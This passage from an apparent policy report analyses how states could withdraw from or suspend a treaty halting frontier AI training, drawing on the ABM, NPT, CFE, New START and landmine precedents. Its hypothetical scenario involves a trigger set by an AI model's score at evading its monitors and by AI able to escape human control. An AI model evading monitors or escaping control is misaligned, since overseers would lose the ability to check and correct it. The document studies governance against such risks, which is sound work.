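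President George W. Bush had argued publicly for months that the ABM Treaty, then almost thirty years old, should not stop the United States from meeting new threats (*The United States' Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, 2002). He gave formal notice on 13 December 2001, and the withdrawal took effect exactly six months later (Federation of American Scientists). Bush said the treaty "hinders our government's ability to develop ways to protect our people" from terrorists and hostile states. In its diplomatic note, the United States concluded that it must develop, test and deploy missile defences for its territory, forces and allies, then repeated the wording of Article XV almost word for word (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*).

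The American case was therefore that the treaty prohibited national missile defences, as intended, and the United States now wanted one. Joyner observes that the United States cited a general change in the world since 1972 rather than a particular extraordinary event clearly related to the treaty's subject. Yet no government, Russia's included, challenged these reasons or claimed that the withdrawal was unlawful.

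Russia called the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty "a mistake" but said it did not feel threatened. It had tried to deter the withdrawal. In April 2000 the Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, approved START II, a treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons, with a law listing the events that would entitle Russia to leave it. Russian Life's *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2000) reproduces the passage that names American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty as one of these events. The day after the American withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that START II, which had never entered into force, no longer bound it.

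Russia's mild reaction is a poor guide to how Tamrin would respond to Orvia. Russia lost little in the short run because it had thousands of warheads and the planned American system was far too small to stop them. In a halt, the notice period might be long enough for the leaving state to prepare a lead that others could not reverse.

### When a treaty has no exit clause

If states signed either version of Barten's proposal unchanged, general treaty law would have to supply the terms for leaving. States codified most of that law in 1969 in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. The United States never ratified the convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

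Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty on the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the parties consent. If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 allows a party to withdraw only if the parties evidently meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and the party must give at least twelve months' notice. Omitting the clause from a halt agreement would therefore make the notice period longer than the NPT's three months. It would also invite a dispute, because a government that wanted to leave would argue, as the Soviet Union did in the 1960s, that a state can always withdraw from a treaty of this kind.

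A state can also claim that circumstances have changed fundamentally, but Article 62 makes this difficult:

- the parties must not have foreseen the change;
- the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent;
- the change must radically transform the duties that remain;
- the change must not result from the claiming state's own breach.

The discovery of a dangerous model would fail as a ground for withdrawal, because a conditional halt exists to deal with that discovery. Finke suggests that the ground most likely to succeed is that a state outside the agreement has gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. Even then, the members could hardly call the change unforeseen if they had discussed it while drafting.

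Under Article 65, a state that relies on one of the convention's grounds must notify the other parties in writing of what it proposes to do and why. If nobody objects within three months, or a shorter period in cases of special urgency, it may go ahead. If somebody objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. After twelve months without one, any party may request a panel of five conciliators, who have another year to issue non-binding recommendations. The full process can take more than two years, longer than Gan's baseline agreement lasts. Neither of the two main states could be made to go through the full process, since the United States is not a party to the convention and China rejected the conciliation article when it joined.

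It is less clear whether Article 65 also applies to a state that uses a treaty's own exit clause. Article 67 lists withdrawals under a treaty's provisions separately from withdrawals under Article 65, which suggests that a state using an exit clause only has to send a signed notice. But the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of twelve states, maintains that the convention's withdrawal rules also apply to the NPT. This could matter to Orvia, because under Article 65 a single objection would delay its withdrawal.

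Under Article 44, a state must normally leave the whole treaty or none of it. Orvia could not drop the ban on training while keeping its right to inspect Tamrin's data centres, although it might try to get the same result by suspending only some of its duties. Under Article 68, a state may revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect, so a government can use a notice to bargain. North Korea withdrew its first NPT notice one day before it would have taken effect.

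Article 70 releases a departing state from future duties but not from obligations that arose before it left. If Orvia secretly trained a model during its six months' notice, it would still be responsible for that breach after leaving. But it could probably keep the model unless the treaty had required it to delete the model.

### How eight treaties handle exit

Finke surveys the exit terms of seven of the treaties below. He lists the NPT's notice period as six months, but the treaty requires three.

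| Treaty | Ground for leaving | Notice | Who receives the reasons | Further limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Extraordinary events | 3 months | All parties and the Security Council | None |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Extraordinary events | 3 months | All parties and the Security Council | None |
| ABM Treaty (1972) | Extraordinary events | 6 months | The other party | None |
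| START (1991) | Extraordinary events | 6 months | The other party | None |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | None required | 6 months | All parties, the treaty's depositary and the Security Council | No exit takes effect while the state is fighting an armed conflict |
| New START (2010) | Extraordinary events | 3 months | The other party | None |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | None required | 12 months | No reasons required | No notice in the first three years |
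| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Extraordinary events | 12 months | The treaty's depositary | The state must keep complying while it is party to an armed conflict |

The depositary is the office that keeps a treaty's official records. START and its successor New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

The main arms control treaties have short notice periods for withdrawal. Finke cites a study of 86 international agreements in which a four-month period would fall at only the 28th percentile, so most of them require longer notice. Members of the Paris Agreement can leave without giving a reason, but none could give notice until three years after it entered into force. A halt treaty could likewise bar notice for a fixed period after activation.

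The two treaties in the table with wartime limits are the closest models for a conditional halt. Governments are most tempted by landmines and nuclear weapons during war, so the drafters prevented withdrawal from taking effect then. The limit applies if the state is at war when its notice expires, even if it gave the notice in peacetime. No state with nuclear weapons has signed the prohibition treaty, and the United States, Russia and China have not joined the Mine Ban Treaty. But all three accepted a similar limit in the 1949 Geneva Conventions, which protect the wounded, prisoners and civilians in war, so they do not reject such a rule in principle.

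### When the trigger is the extraordinary event

Suppose the treaty between Orvia and Tamrin contained an extraordinary-events clause. In April, Orvia expects its next model to evade its monitors too often, but the worst score so far is seven, which is within the limit. Read literally, the clause gives Orvia weak grounds for withdrawing, because nothing has yet jeopardised its supreme interests. In September the score is twelve, and both governments declare the trigger met. Orvia can now cite an event that is plainly extraordinary and related to the treaty's subject, and that Tamrin has certified. The clause therefore gives Orvia its best case for withdrawing just as the halt takes effect.

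Orvia could easily write its notice. It could argue that AI that can escape human control now exists, that other countries will soon have it, and that the halt prevents Orvia from developing defences against it. Bush made much the same argument about missiles, and no government contested it on legal grounds.

Tamrin could reply that an event the parties provided for in detail is not extraordinary. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention requires states to interpret a treaty in good faith and in the light of its object and purpose, and a reading under which the trigger cancels the halt would leave the treaty with no purpose. Tamrin probably has the better legal argument, but it has nobody to take it to, because a self-judging clause leaves the decision to Orvia. The good-faith requirement would not help much either, since Orvia's government may sincerely believe what it has written.

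Tamrin could also use the clause. Its hostile neighbour has a nine-month lead and has just built a model that its own engineers can't reliably monitor, which is close to the threat of Chinese bombs that worried the negotiators in 1963. The trigger would give both states a reason to withdraw, but Tamrin's reason would seem closer to the clause's original purpose.

Drafters could try to close this gap in three ways. They could declare that a finding that the trigger is met never counts as an extraordinary event, but Orvia would cite a related event instead, such as a refused inspection or a large data centre in a country outside the treaty. They could replace the general phrase with a short list of grounds, as the British and Americans wanted in 1963, and limit it to proven cheating and outsiders passing the compute threshold. That would rule out the trigger as a ground, but someone would have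 to decide what had been proven. They could also limit the treaty's subject to loss of control, which would give a state fewer events to cite than the broader 2025 provisions would.

Copying the wartime rule would do the most to prevent withdrawal during a halt. If a notice expired during a halt, the withdrawal would take effect only once the halt ended. Orvia's April notice would run out in October, a few weeks after training stopped, so Orvia would have to stay. It could still try to delay the September test until its withdrawal had taken effect. But a government would be giving up its lawful exit for as long as the halt lasted, and under Barten's proposal nobody knows how long that would be. Washington and Beijing would be more likely to accept the rule if the halt ended on a fixed date unless both agreed to continue it.

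## North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Iran's threat to follow

North Korea is the only state that has used the NPT's withdrawal clause. It gave notice in March 1993, suspended the notice one day before it took effect, and declared in January 2003 that only one more day of notice was needed to complete its exit. The case somewhat resembles a state leaving a halt when it takes effect, because North Korea first gave notice when a duty that had placed little burden on it for seven years was about to become much more demanding.

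### Cheap membership, 1985 to 1992

North Korea joined the treaty on 12 December 1985, largely to get reactors. According to its state news agency, KCNA (2003), the Soviet Union would supply nuclear technology only if North Korea joined and accepted inspections. Within 18 months of joining, members without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement that lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, check their nuclear material. North Korea took six years and blamed American nuclear weapons in South Korea for the delay.

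North Korea used those years to develop its nuclear site at Yongbyon. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* records that a small reactor there began operating in 1986. Around 1987, North Korea started building a plant at the site that could extract plutonium from used fuel.

### The notice of 1993

Inspections began in May 1992, and the inspectors' measurements soon suggested that North Korea had made plutonium it had not declared. The agency asked to see two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, and North Korea refused. In February 1993 the agency's director general requested a special inspection, which the safeguards agreement provided for in such cases. North Korea refused again, and on 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

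According to KCNA, the two sites were military, the IAEA was acting on American intelligence, and its demand to inspect them threatened the country's supreme interests. KCNA also complained that the United States had resumed a large military exercise with South Korea. The extraordinary event that North Korea cited was therefore, in large part, the treaty's own inspection system starting to work. Orvia could similarly cite the trigger itself as its reason for leaving.

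The three months' notice gave other governments time to respond. On 1 April the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council. On 11 May the Council voted 13 to 0, with China and Pakistan abstaining, "to invite" North Korea to meet its obligations, according to an IAEA paper published by the United Nations. It imposed no penalty. Direct talks with the United States achieved more. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect, the two governments issued a joint statement in which Washington promised not to threaten North Korea with force, and North Korea "suspended the effectuation" of its withdrawal.

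Governments disagreed about the legal effect of suspending a withdrawal notice. According to a 1993 newsletter from WISE, an anti-nuclear network, Western lawyers considered North Korea still a member, while North Korea said it had left and had paused the effect only to allow talks. For the next year North Korea let inspectors do little more than maintain their cameras and seals, while the IAEA insisted on full inspections. The United States may have encouraged the ambiguity, though the evidence comes from North Korea, whose position it supports. A 1994 North Korean memorandum in the IAEA's records quotes Thomas Hubbard, a State Department official, as saying that the United States understood the country's "unique status" and wanted it to meet technical requirements rather than the agency's legal ones.

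The pause also gave North Korea time to unload the reactor's fuel. It did so in May 1994, so quickly that inspectors could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history, which they needed to tell whether North Korea had diverted plutonium in earlier years. In June the IAEA's board cut off most technical aid to North Korea, which left the agency three days later but did not leave the treaty.

### The freeze and its collapse

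A visit by former US president Jimmy Carter calmed the crisis, and the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze and eventually dismantle its reactors and its plutonium plant. According to NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, it also promised to store its used fuel safely and dispose of it without extracting plutonium. In return, an American-led consortium would build two modern power reactors and deliver 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. North Korea could put off full compliance with its safeguards agreement until the key nuclear parts of the new reactors were due to arrive. So the IAEA monitored the frozen sites for eight years without settling the question that had started the crisis.

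Both sides had complaints. The framework's target for completing the first reactor was 2003, but workers poured its first concrete only in August 2002. KCNA adds that the oil deliveries were irregular. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a programme for enriching uranium for weapons, an admission they later denied making. The consortium stopped the oil deliveries in December.

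North Korea then undid the freeze in less than three weeks. On 12 December it announced that it was lifting the freeze. According to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*, it cut the seals and disrupted the surveillance equipment between 22 and 24 December, and the inspectors left on the 31st. North Korea said it would restart the reactor within one to two months. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty only on 10 January 2003, after removing everything the treaty's inspectors relied on. The White House spokesman, Ari Fleischer, called the withdrawal "secondary" to the news that North Korea had been violating the treaty as a member.

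### The claim that one more day was enough

North Korea's statement of 10 January, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *North Korea Announces Withdrawal from NPT, January 10*, declares an "automatic and immediate effectuation" of its withdrawal. North Korea reasoned that it had already served all but one day of its three months' notice in 1993. The 1993 joint statement had let it suspend the withdrawal for as long as it thought necessary, and it argued that it could now let the last day pass because Washington had broken its commitments. Its UN ambassador, Pak Gil Yon, gave 11 January as the effective date, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2003).

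Mohamed ElBaradei, who then headed the IAEA, replied the same day that a decision to withdraw takes effect after three months. On his reading, North Korea would leave on 10 April. According to the non-proliferation researchers du Preez and Potter (2003), this was the general view that spring, although the parties never formally adopted it.

ElBaradei seems to have had the better case. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect, but it has no provision for suspending one and resuming it years later. If a state could hold a notice one day short of expiry for almost a decade, other governments would lose the three months' warning that the notice period is meant to give them. North Korea had also changed its reasons. Its 2003 letter to the other parties complained of President Bush's "axis of evil" and of American plans for pre-emptive strikes, neither of which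 could have appeared in a notice given in 1993. It had also promised in the Agreed Framework to remain a party to the treaty, which is hard to reconcile with its view that it had almost completed its withdrawal.

Even so, if Asada is right about defective notices, North Korea may not have been kept in the treaty by its notice. Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, finds some support for this in the wording of Article X, which makes the three months' notice a promise rather than a condition of withdrawal. On that reading, North Korea may have left at once. A government could also argue that the withdrawal was never valid.

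Whether North Korea left in January or April mattered because its safeguards agreement lasted only as long as its membership in the treaty. On ElBaradei's reading, it owed the inspectors access for three more months. It ignored that duty, and after April the only remaining question was whether it had left the treaty at all.

No official body has decided whether North Korea has left the treaty. According to the IAEA's fact sheet, neither the parties, nor the treaty's three depositary governments (Russia, Britain and the United States), nor the Security Council has issued an agreed statement. The agency says that it can't decide the matter because it is not a party. Du Preez and Potter attribute much of this silence to China and Russia, which resisted formal discussion in the Council and were likely to block a joint statement by the parties too. The other governments probably had their own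 reasons to avoid the question. Accepting the exit would have meant conceding that a state caught cheating could leave the treaty, while rejecting it would have meant treating each later step towards a bomb as a breach, and they had no agreed response to one.

### The Security Council in 2003 and 2006

The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Council on 12 February 2003. The Council discussed the case on 9 April, the day before North Korea's withdrawal took effect by ElBaradei's reading. Its members "expressed their concern" and supported more diplomacy. On 8 April, China had stalled a statement criticizing North Korea. The United States had helped put the case on the agenda but did not press for action, and the war in Iraq had already divided the Council. North Korea had also warned that it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war. Du Preez and Potter think this warning influenced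 the members.

In July 2006 the Council condemned North Korean missile launches and urged the country to return to talks on its nuclear programme. North Korea reported a nuclear test on 9 October, and five days later the Council imposed sanctions and demanded that it give up its programme, return to the NPT and accept inspections. The word "return" seems to imply that North Korea had left, but the Council has never said when. The test prompted the sanctions, which came 45 months after North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003.

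The test also brought no lasting change at Yongbyon. In February 2007 North Korea agreed in talks with five other countries to shut the site down, and in July IAEA inspectors confirmed that five facilities were shut down. Fourteen months later it had the seals removed from the plutonium plant. In April 2009 it ended all cooperation, and the inspectors left for good.

### What the clause achieved

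In 1993 the three-month notice period gave diplomats a deadline. They opened talks before it passed, and sixteen months later those talks led to a freeze that lasted eight years. But North Korea accepted the freeze in exchange for reactors and oil, and it might have bargained for these even if the treaty had no withdrawal clause. In 2003 North Korea denied that it owed any notice. The other members still counted three months, but did little in that time beyond expressing concern.

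Article X also obliged North Korea to explain its withdrawal in public, and it blamed American hostility and said it had "no intention to produce nuclear weapons". Its later nuclear test showed that this promise was worthless, but other governments could still quote the statement back to it. The explanation may have been partly meant to open negotiations, since the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNET Week in Review 10 January, 2003* (2003) reports that North Korea said it might reverse its decision if oil shipments resumed.

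The clause did not stop the programme, and North Korea faced no prompt penalty for leaving. By 2003, it had already done much of the work needed to build a weapon. Du Preez and Potter report that it was widely believed to have separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs, although there was no public proof. It also still had the fuel rods it had unloaded in 1994, and in early 2003 it reportedly began moving them towards the plutonium plant.

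Treaty membership helped North Korea with this, but little of the help was direct aid. Soviet help in building the Yongbyon complex dates mostly from the 1950s and 1960s, long before North Korea joined. According to KCNA, the reactors that the Soviet Union promised it as a member never got beyond a site survey. As a party, North Korea gained six years without full inspections, and later a freeze that left its equipment and fuel in place, so it could resume from where it had stopped.

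### Iran since the strikes of June 2025

Iran has been a party to the treaty since 1970. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and its parliament put the suspension into law that summer. A second war began on 28 February 2026. Since the suspension, Iran has allowed visits to some undamaged sites but none to the bombed ones. According to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026), inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station in the quarter before the IAEA board's November meeting.

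Before the strikes, the agency calculated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% needed for weapons. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs. Nobody outside Iran can say where the uranium is now. In a November report, described in Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the IAEA said it can't rule out that Iran has diverted some of its declared material.

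The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025, over uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to AP's *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes a finding in June 2026 over refused access. On 9 September the board voted by 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, with Russia, China and Niger against. The Council is unlikely to act against Iran for now. By 17 September, Russia and China had vetoed an American draft to extend the work of the Council's expert panel on Iran, according to *Russia, China veto US backed anti-Iran resolution at UN Security Council* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster.

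Later that month, a member of parliament, Hossein Ali Haji Deligani, submitted a withdrawal bill under the most urgent procedure, saying membership brought Iran only harm (Mehr News Agency's *NPT withdrawal bill submitted to parliament presiding board*). In October another member counted ten such bills, and by November calls to reconsider membership had spread to the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader (Press TV's *Iran’s NPT exit debate* (2026)). None of this commits the government. Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the parliament's security commission, said parliament would pass a bill as soon as the state decided to withdraw (Vestnik Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*).

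Until then the bills serve mainly as a threat. Al-Ahed News, a partisan outlet sympathetic to Tehran, reports that the secretary of Iran's security council, Mohsen Rezaei, kept to the policy of not building weapons but called withdrawal a possible response to American and Israeli pressure (*Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*). The foreign ministry says Iran will observe its treaty duties while it is a member (Zee News, *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*), which is hard to reconcile with barring inspectors. President Masoud Pezeshkian has offered inspections as part of a wider agreement. More recently, a hostile editorial in The Jewish Press quoted Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, as saying the agency could not demand inspections until it condemned the attacks (*Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall*, 2026).

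### Why a state under attack might stay or leave

Iran has security and legal reasons to leave the treaty. Membership did not protect its sites from bombing, and its mission in Vienna says that information gathered by inspectors could help an enemy choose targets. Some Iranians conclude that only a bomb would make the country safe. Leaving would also end Iran's legal obligation to admit inspectors, since its safeguards agreement would lapse with its membership.

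Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian diplomat, argues against leaving the treaty in *نباید در دام ساخت بمب اتمی بیفتیم/ خطر جنگ دوباره جدی است*, an article reported by the Persian news site Tabnak. He accepts that the treaty has been enforced unfairly, but he thinks that a state that leaves and sets out to build a weapon loses legal and diplomatic support and becomes more exposed to attack before it has a usable deterrent. Iran depends on Russian and Chinese vetoes, and neither country supports an exit, according to Melnikova (2026), in *Скорого выхода Ирана из ДНЯО ожидать не следует. И вот почему*, an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia.

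A state already at war that gave three months' notice would also be telling its enemies how long they had to strike. North Korea ran less of a risk in 2003 because its artillery could already hit Seoul, which probably protected it while it worked on a bomb. Iran has less such protection and has been bombed in two wars. It has also already obtained most of what leaving would allow, though it is in breach as a result, and it can threaten to leave only while it is still a member.

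### What a halt can borrow from these cases

One completed exit is very little evidence, and North Korea was poor and isolated, with few commercial ties to lose. The states most likely to leave an AI halt are great powers. They have vetoes in the Council but also much more trade and many more alliances at stake, so the case doesn't show whether they would be more or less willing to leave. It is also weak evidence of how quickly they could act. North Korea tested a weapon 45 months after announcing its exit, while Orvia might need only to restart a training run.

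Some details of these cases apply better to an AI halt. North Korea kept its reactor, fuel and plutonium plant through eight years of freeze, and breaking the seals on them alerted other governments but hardly slowed North Korea down. A halt that left data centres intact and let Orvia keep its September model would put Orvia in much the same position. Iran's complaint could also recur. If a government believed that inspectors' reports on its data centres could help an enemy attack them with missiles or hackers, it might shut the inspectors out while insisting that it was still observing the halt.

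Orvia could also suspend its withdrawal notice, as North Korea did. It could announce its withdrawal on 1 October, suspend the notice on 31 March as a gesture of goodwill, and from then on claim that it could leave on one day's notice. Orvia would still be a party, but Tamrin would no longer have six months' warning of its departure. Drafters could prevent this fairly easily by allowing a party to revoke a notice but not suspend it, and by requiring any new notice to run for the full period.

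## Suspending a treaty without leaving it

North Korea suspended only its notice of withdrawal, but Russia (twice) and Ukraine have suspended a treaty itself, as Orvia did when it resumed training over a refused inspection. The three treaties that Russia and Ukraine suspended have clauses on withdrawal but none on suspension, so the argument over each case depended on the general law of treaties.

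### The legal grounds

The Vienna Convention lets a state suspend a treaty if the treaty provides for it or if all the parties consent (Article 57; FCDO 1980). Otherwise, the state needs a ground for suspension, and the two that matter here are another party's breach and a change of circumstances.

Under Article 60, if one party to a two-state treaty commits a material breach, the other may suspend the treaty in whole or in part. A breach is material if a party repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose. If Tamrin kept inspectors out of one site for a week, Orvia would struggle to call that material. If Tamrin closed every data centre to them, Orvia would have a strong case, because it could no longer tell whether Tamrin had halted.

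In a larger treaty, the other parties can suspend by unanimous agreement, and a party specially affected by the breach can suspend its duties towards the violator. Any party may also suspend its duties towards everyone if the breach "radically changes the position of every party". The drafters of this rule had disarmament treaties in mind, and it easily fits a halt, in which each state stops only because its rivals have. One proven case of secret training could therefore entitle every member to resume, which might deter cheating but could also end the halt for all of them.

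A state may suspend a treaty for changed circumstances only if it meets the strict conditions that Article 62 sets for withdrawal. The Article 65 procedure, with its three-month wait, also applies to suspension on either ground. A state that stops complying overnight has usually skipped this procedure, but the convention allows a state that gave no notice to raise its grounds later, when another party complains.

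Under Article 72, suspension releases a state from performing the treaty but leaves its other legal relations with the parties intact. The state must also refrain from acts "tending to obstruct the resumption" of the treaty. A state that moves tanks forward during a suspension can move them back. But if Orvia trained a much stronger model during a suspension, it could delete the model afterwards, while its engineers would keep what they had learned. Tamrin could argue that any frontier training during a suspension breaks Article 72, and drafters would do well to prohibit such training explicitly in the treaty.

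### Russia and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe

The members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in 1990. It set equal limits for the two blocs on tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons, and the parties exchanged data and inspected each other's forces. The treaty eliminated more than 72,000 pieces of equipment, according to *NATO Allies Suspend Participation in CFE Treaty* (Giveh and Kimball, 2023). After the Warsaw Pact dissolved, the parties agreed on an adapted version in 1999. NATO's members would not ratify it until Russia removed its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised.

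In July 2007 President Vladimir Putin decreed that Russia would stop carrying out the original treaty in 150 days unless NATO met its concerns. The treaty requires the same 150 days' notice for withdrawal. Russia's statement, reproduced in OSCE's *533rd Plenary Meeting of the Forum* (2007), cited "exceptional circumstances" related to the treaty's content that affected Russia's security. This is close to the wording of an extraordinary-events clause, although Russia was not withdrawing. Russia mainly complained that the treaty belonged to the Cold War and that NATO was blocking the new version with unrelated demands. It wanted compensation for NATO's enlargement, an end to the special limits on forces at its northern and southern edges, and for Slovenia and the three Baltic states to join the treaty.

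On 12 December Russia stopped supplying data, receiving inspectors and sending out its own. It had been hosting about 50 inspections a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends CFE Treaty Implementation*. Russia declared that the ceilings no longer bound it, but said it did not plan to build up its forces "on a massive scale". It kept its seat in the treaty's consultative body and gave European governments a separate report on its forces, with less precise information on weapons and their locations.

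That same day, NATO (2007) objected that the treaty did not provide for suspension and urged Russia to reverse its decision. But the allies chose not to respond in kind, and that week they handed over their own data as usual. They seem to have expected a short suspension. European officials whom the Arms Control Association interviewed in November had agreed that the best outcome would be for Russia to "suspend its suspension".

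The allies kept this up for almost four years. A last round of talks stalled in the summer of 2011, partly because Russia would not accept that foreign troops need the host country's consent. On 22 November that year, the United States announced that it would no longer accept Russian inspections or give Russia data. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Suspends CFE Treaty Implementation* reports that Washington promised to stay within the limits, keep performing its duties towards all the other parties, and resume in full if Russia did. Belgium and Bulgaria were among the allies that made similar statements that day, according to the Dutch government's register of treaty communications, *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*.

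Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia's withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023) reports that Russia left the treaty's consultative body in 2015. Russia formally withdrew from the treaty on 7 November 2023, almost sixteen years after suspending it. Its foreign ministry said the treaty had "finally become history for us", in a statement quoted by DW. The suspension had already given Russia as much freedom as leaving could, and Giveh and Kimball note that the withdrawal had no effect on Russia's military posture.

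NATO's members then suspended the treaty themselves, NATO said, "for as long as necessary". Sullivan (2023), in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension*, gave the American legal case almost in the words of Article 62, arguing that Russia's withdrawal and its war against Ukraine had altered circumstances essential to the parties' consent and had "radically transformed" their obligations. The suspension took effect after one month rather than three. The allies had complained in 2007 that the treaty contained no right to suspend, but they had also reserved their right to suspend it under general law, which they used in 2023. This makes it harder for them to object when another state suspends a treaty that has no suspension clause, though they can still dispute that state's grounds.

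### New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed launchers each. Each country could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, and on some inspections the inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads.

The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, when the United States wanted to restart them, Russia declared its sites temporarily exempt and complained that Western travel restrictions kept its own inspectors away. The United States formally accused it of non-compliance in January 2023. When Putin announced on 21 February that Russia was suspending the treaty, nobody had inspected a Russian missile base under it for almost three years. Russia had kept inspectors out without having to expel any, simply by not letting them back in. A state in an AI halt could do the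 same after any interruption that both sides had accepted, such as an epidemic or a security scare at a data centre.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Putin's conditions for returning to New START were that Washington end its support for Ukraine and that future arms control talks include Britain and France. These conditions had little to do with how the United States was carrying out the treaty. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, and on these grounds it probably was, since supporting Ukraine did not breach New START.

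Russia stopped sending data, notifications and telemetry (the measurements a missile transmits during a test flight). It promised to respect the numerical limits and to keep announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The United States responded by withholding the same kinds of information. It called these steps countermeasures, which the law permits an injured state to take to push a violator back into compliance, but Russia still did not comply.

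The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 while Russia's suspension was still in force. Putin had offered in September 2025 to observe the limits informally for another year, without verification. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Trump called this a good idea but that his government never formally answered. Negotiators reportedly discussed a six-month understanding in Abu Dhabi. The Kremlin confirmed this, but American officials did not. On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did.

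Since then the two sides have mostly discussed the possibility of talks. American officials want China included, and China refuses to join at this stage. Melnikova wrote in October that Moscow and Washington had no nuclear arms control treaty, no tacit understanding and no negotiations on a new treaty. On 19 October Trump said he was willing to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and Xi, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. When the three met in Shenzhen a month later, they agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova's (2026) *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, but this does not commit any of them to a limit.

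New START's end also bears on how long a halt should last. Washington and Beijing might insist on a halt with a fixed end date, but a state that wanted to escape it could suspend it and wait for the date to pass. Drafters could remove that incentive by not counting time any party spends in suspension toward the halt's term.

### What the United States could still see

The United States could still assess Russia's arsenal after the suspension. The Federation of American Scientists reports that successive State Department assessments found no large-scale activity above the limits. The department was less certain in its assessment for 2024, which said Russia was "probably close" to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have exceeded it by a small number at times.

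That judgement came from national technical means, the satellites and other sensors a state uses to watch another from outside. These are good at finding missile silos, submarines and bombers, but they can't see inside the nose of a missile, so analysts have to estimate how many warheads it carries. Without inspections, the United States could rule out a large violation but not a small one.

For nuclear weapons this was tolerable, because a few warheads more or less make no difference to a country with 1,550. Warheads in storage are the larger risk. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that hundreds could go onto American bombers within days or weeks, and that fully loading missiles, submarines and bombers could nearly double both countries' deployed arsenals. Inspections would have helped each side notice such loading by the other, though they did not prevent it.

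A halt on frontier training would depend much more than New START did on what happens inside buildings, and satellites can't show whether a data centre's chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Ten hidden warheads over the New START limit would have been trivial, but one hidden training run could be the whole violation of a halt. NTI notes that suspending New START also meant losing the treaty's standing commission, where the two sides could raise doubts in private. If Orvia suspended a halt, Tamrin would lose a similar channel just when it most wanted to use it.

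### Ukraine and the ban on landmines

Ukraine joined the Mine Ban Treaty in peacetime and has been at war with Russia, which never joined. In June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree to take Ukraine out of the treaty. Poland and several other states near Russia, all at peace, were leaving by ordinary notice, but under the treaty's wartime rule, a notice from Ukraine would have no effect until the war ended. In July Ukraine told the United Nations, the treaty's depositary, that it was suspending the treaty's operation instead.

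Several other parties objected, and the treaty's text gives them a strong case. It forbids the use of anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances", has no clause on suspension, and keeps a state bound while it is at war. That wartime rule would achieve nothing if a state at war could simply suspend the treaty.

The Vienna Convention gives Ukraine little help. Article 60 allows suspension over another party's breach, but Russia never joined the treaty and so can't have breached it. Even if Russia were a party, Article 60 excludes provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties, and many lawyers would put a ban on landmines in that class. Ukraine could still argue that circumstances have changed, but that argument only works if the parties did not foresee the change, and they had written a rule for war. Ukraine's defenders can reply that the negotiators in 1997 were not thinking of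 an invasion on this scale by a neighbour that uses mines freely. Some governments that care about the treaty were presumably reluctant to press a country under attack. No court has ruled on the dispute, and Ukraine acts as though the ban does not bind it.

For a halt, this is the most troubling of the three cases. If a halt treaty included the wartime rule, a state that wanted to train could suspend its obligations, as Ukraine did. The drafters could close this gap with one sentence barring parties from suspending the training ban during a halt except on grounds the treaty lists. Orvia could still break this rule, but it could not plausibly claim to be acting lawfully.

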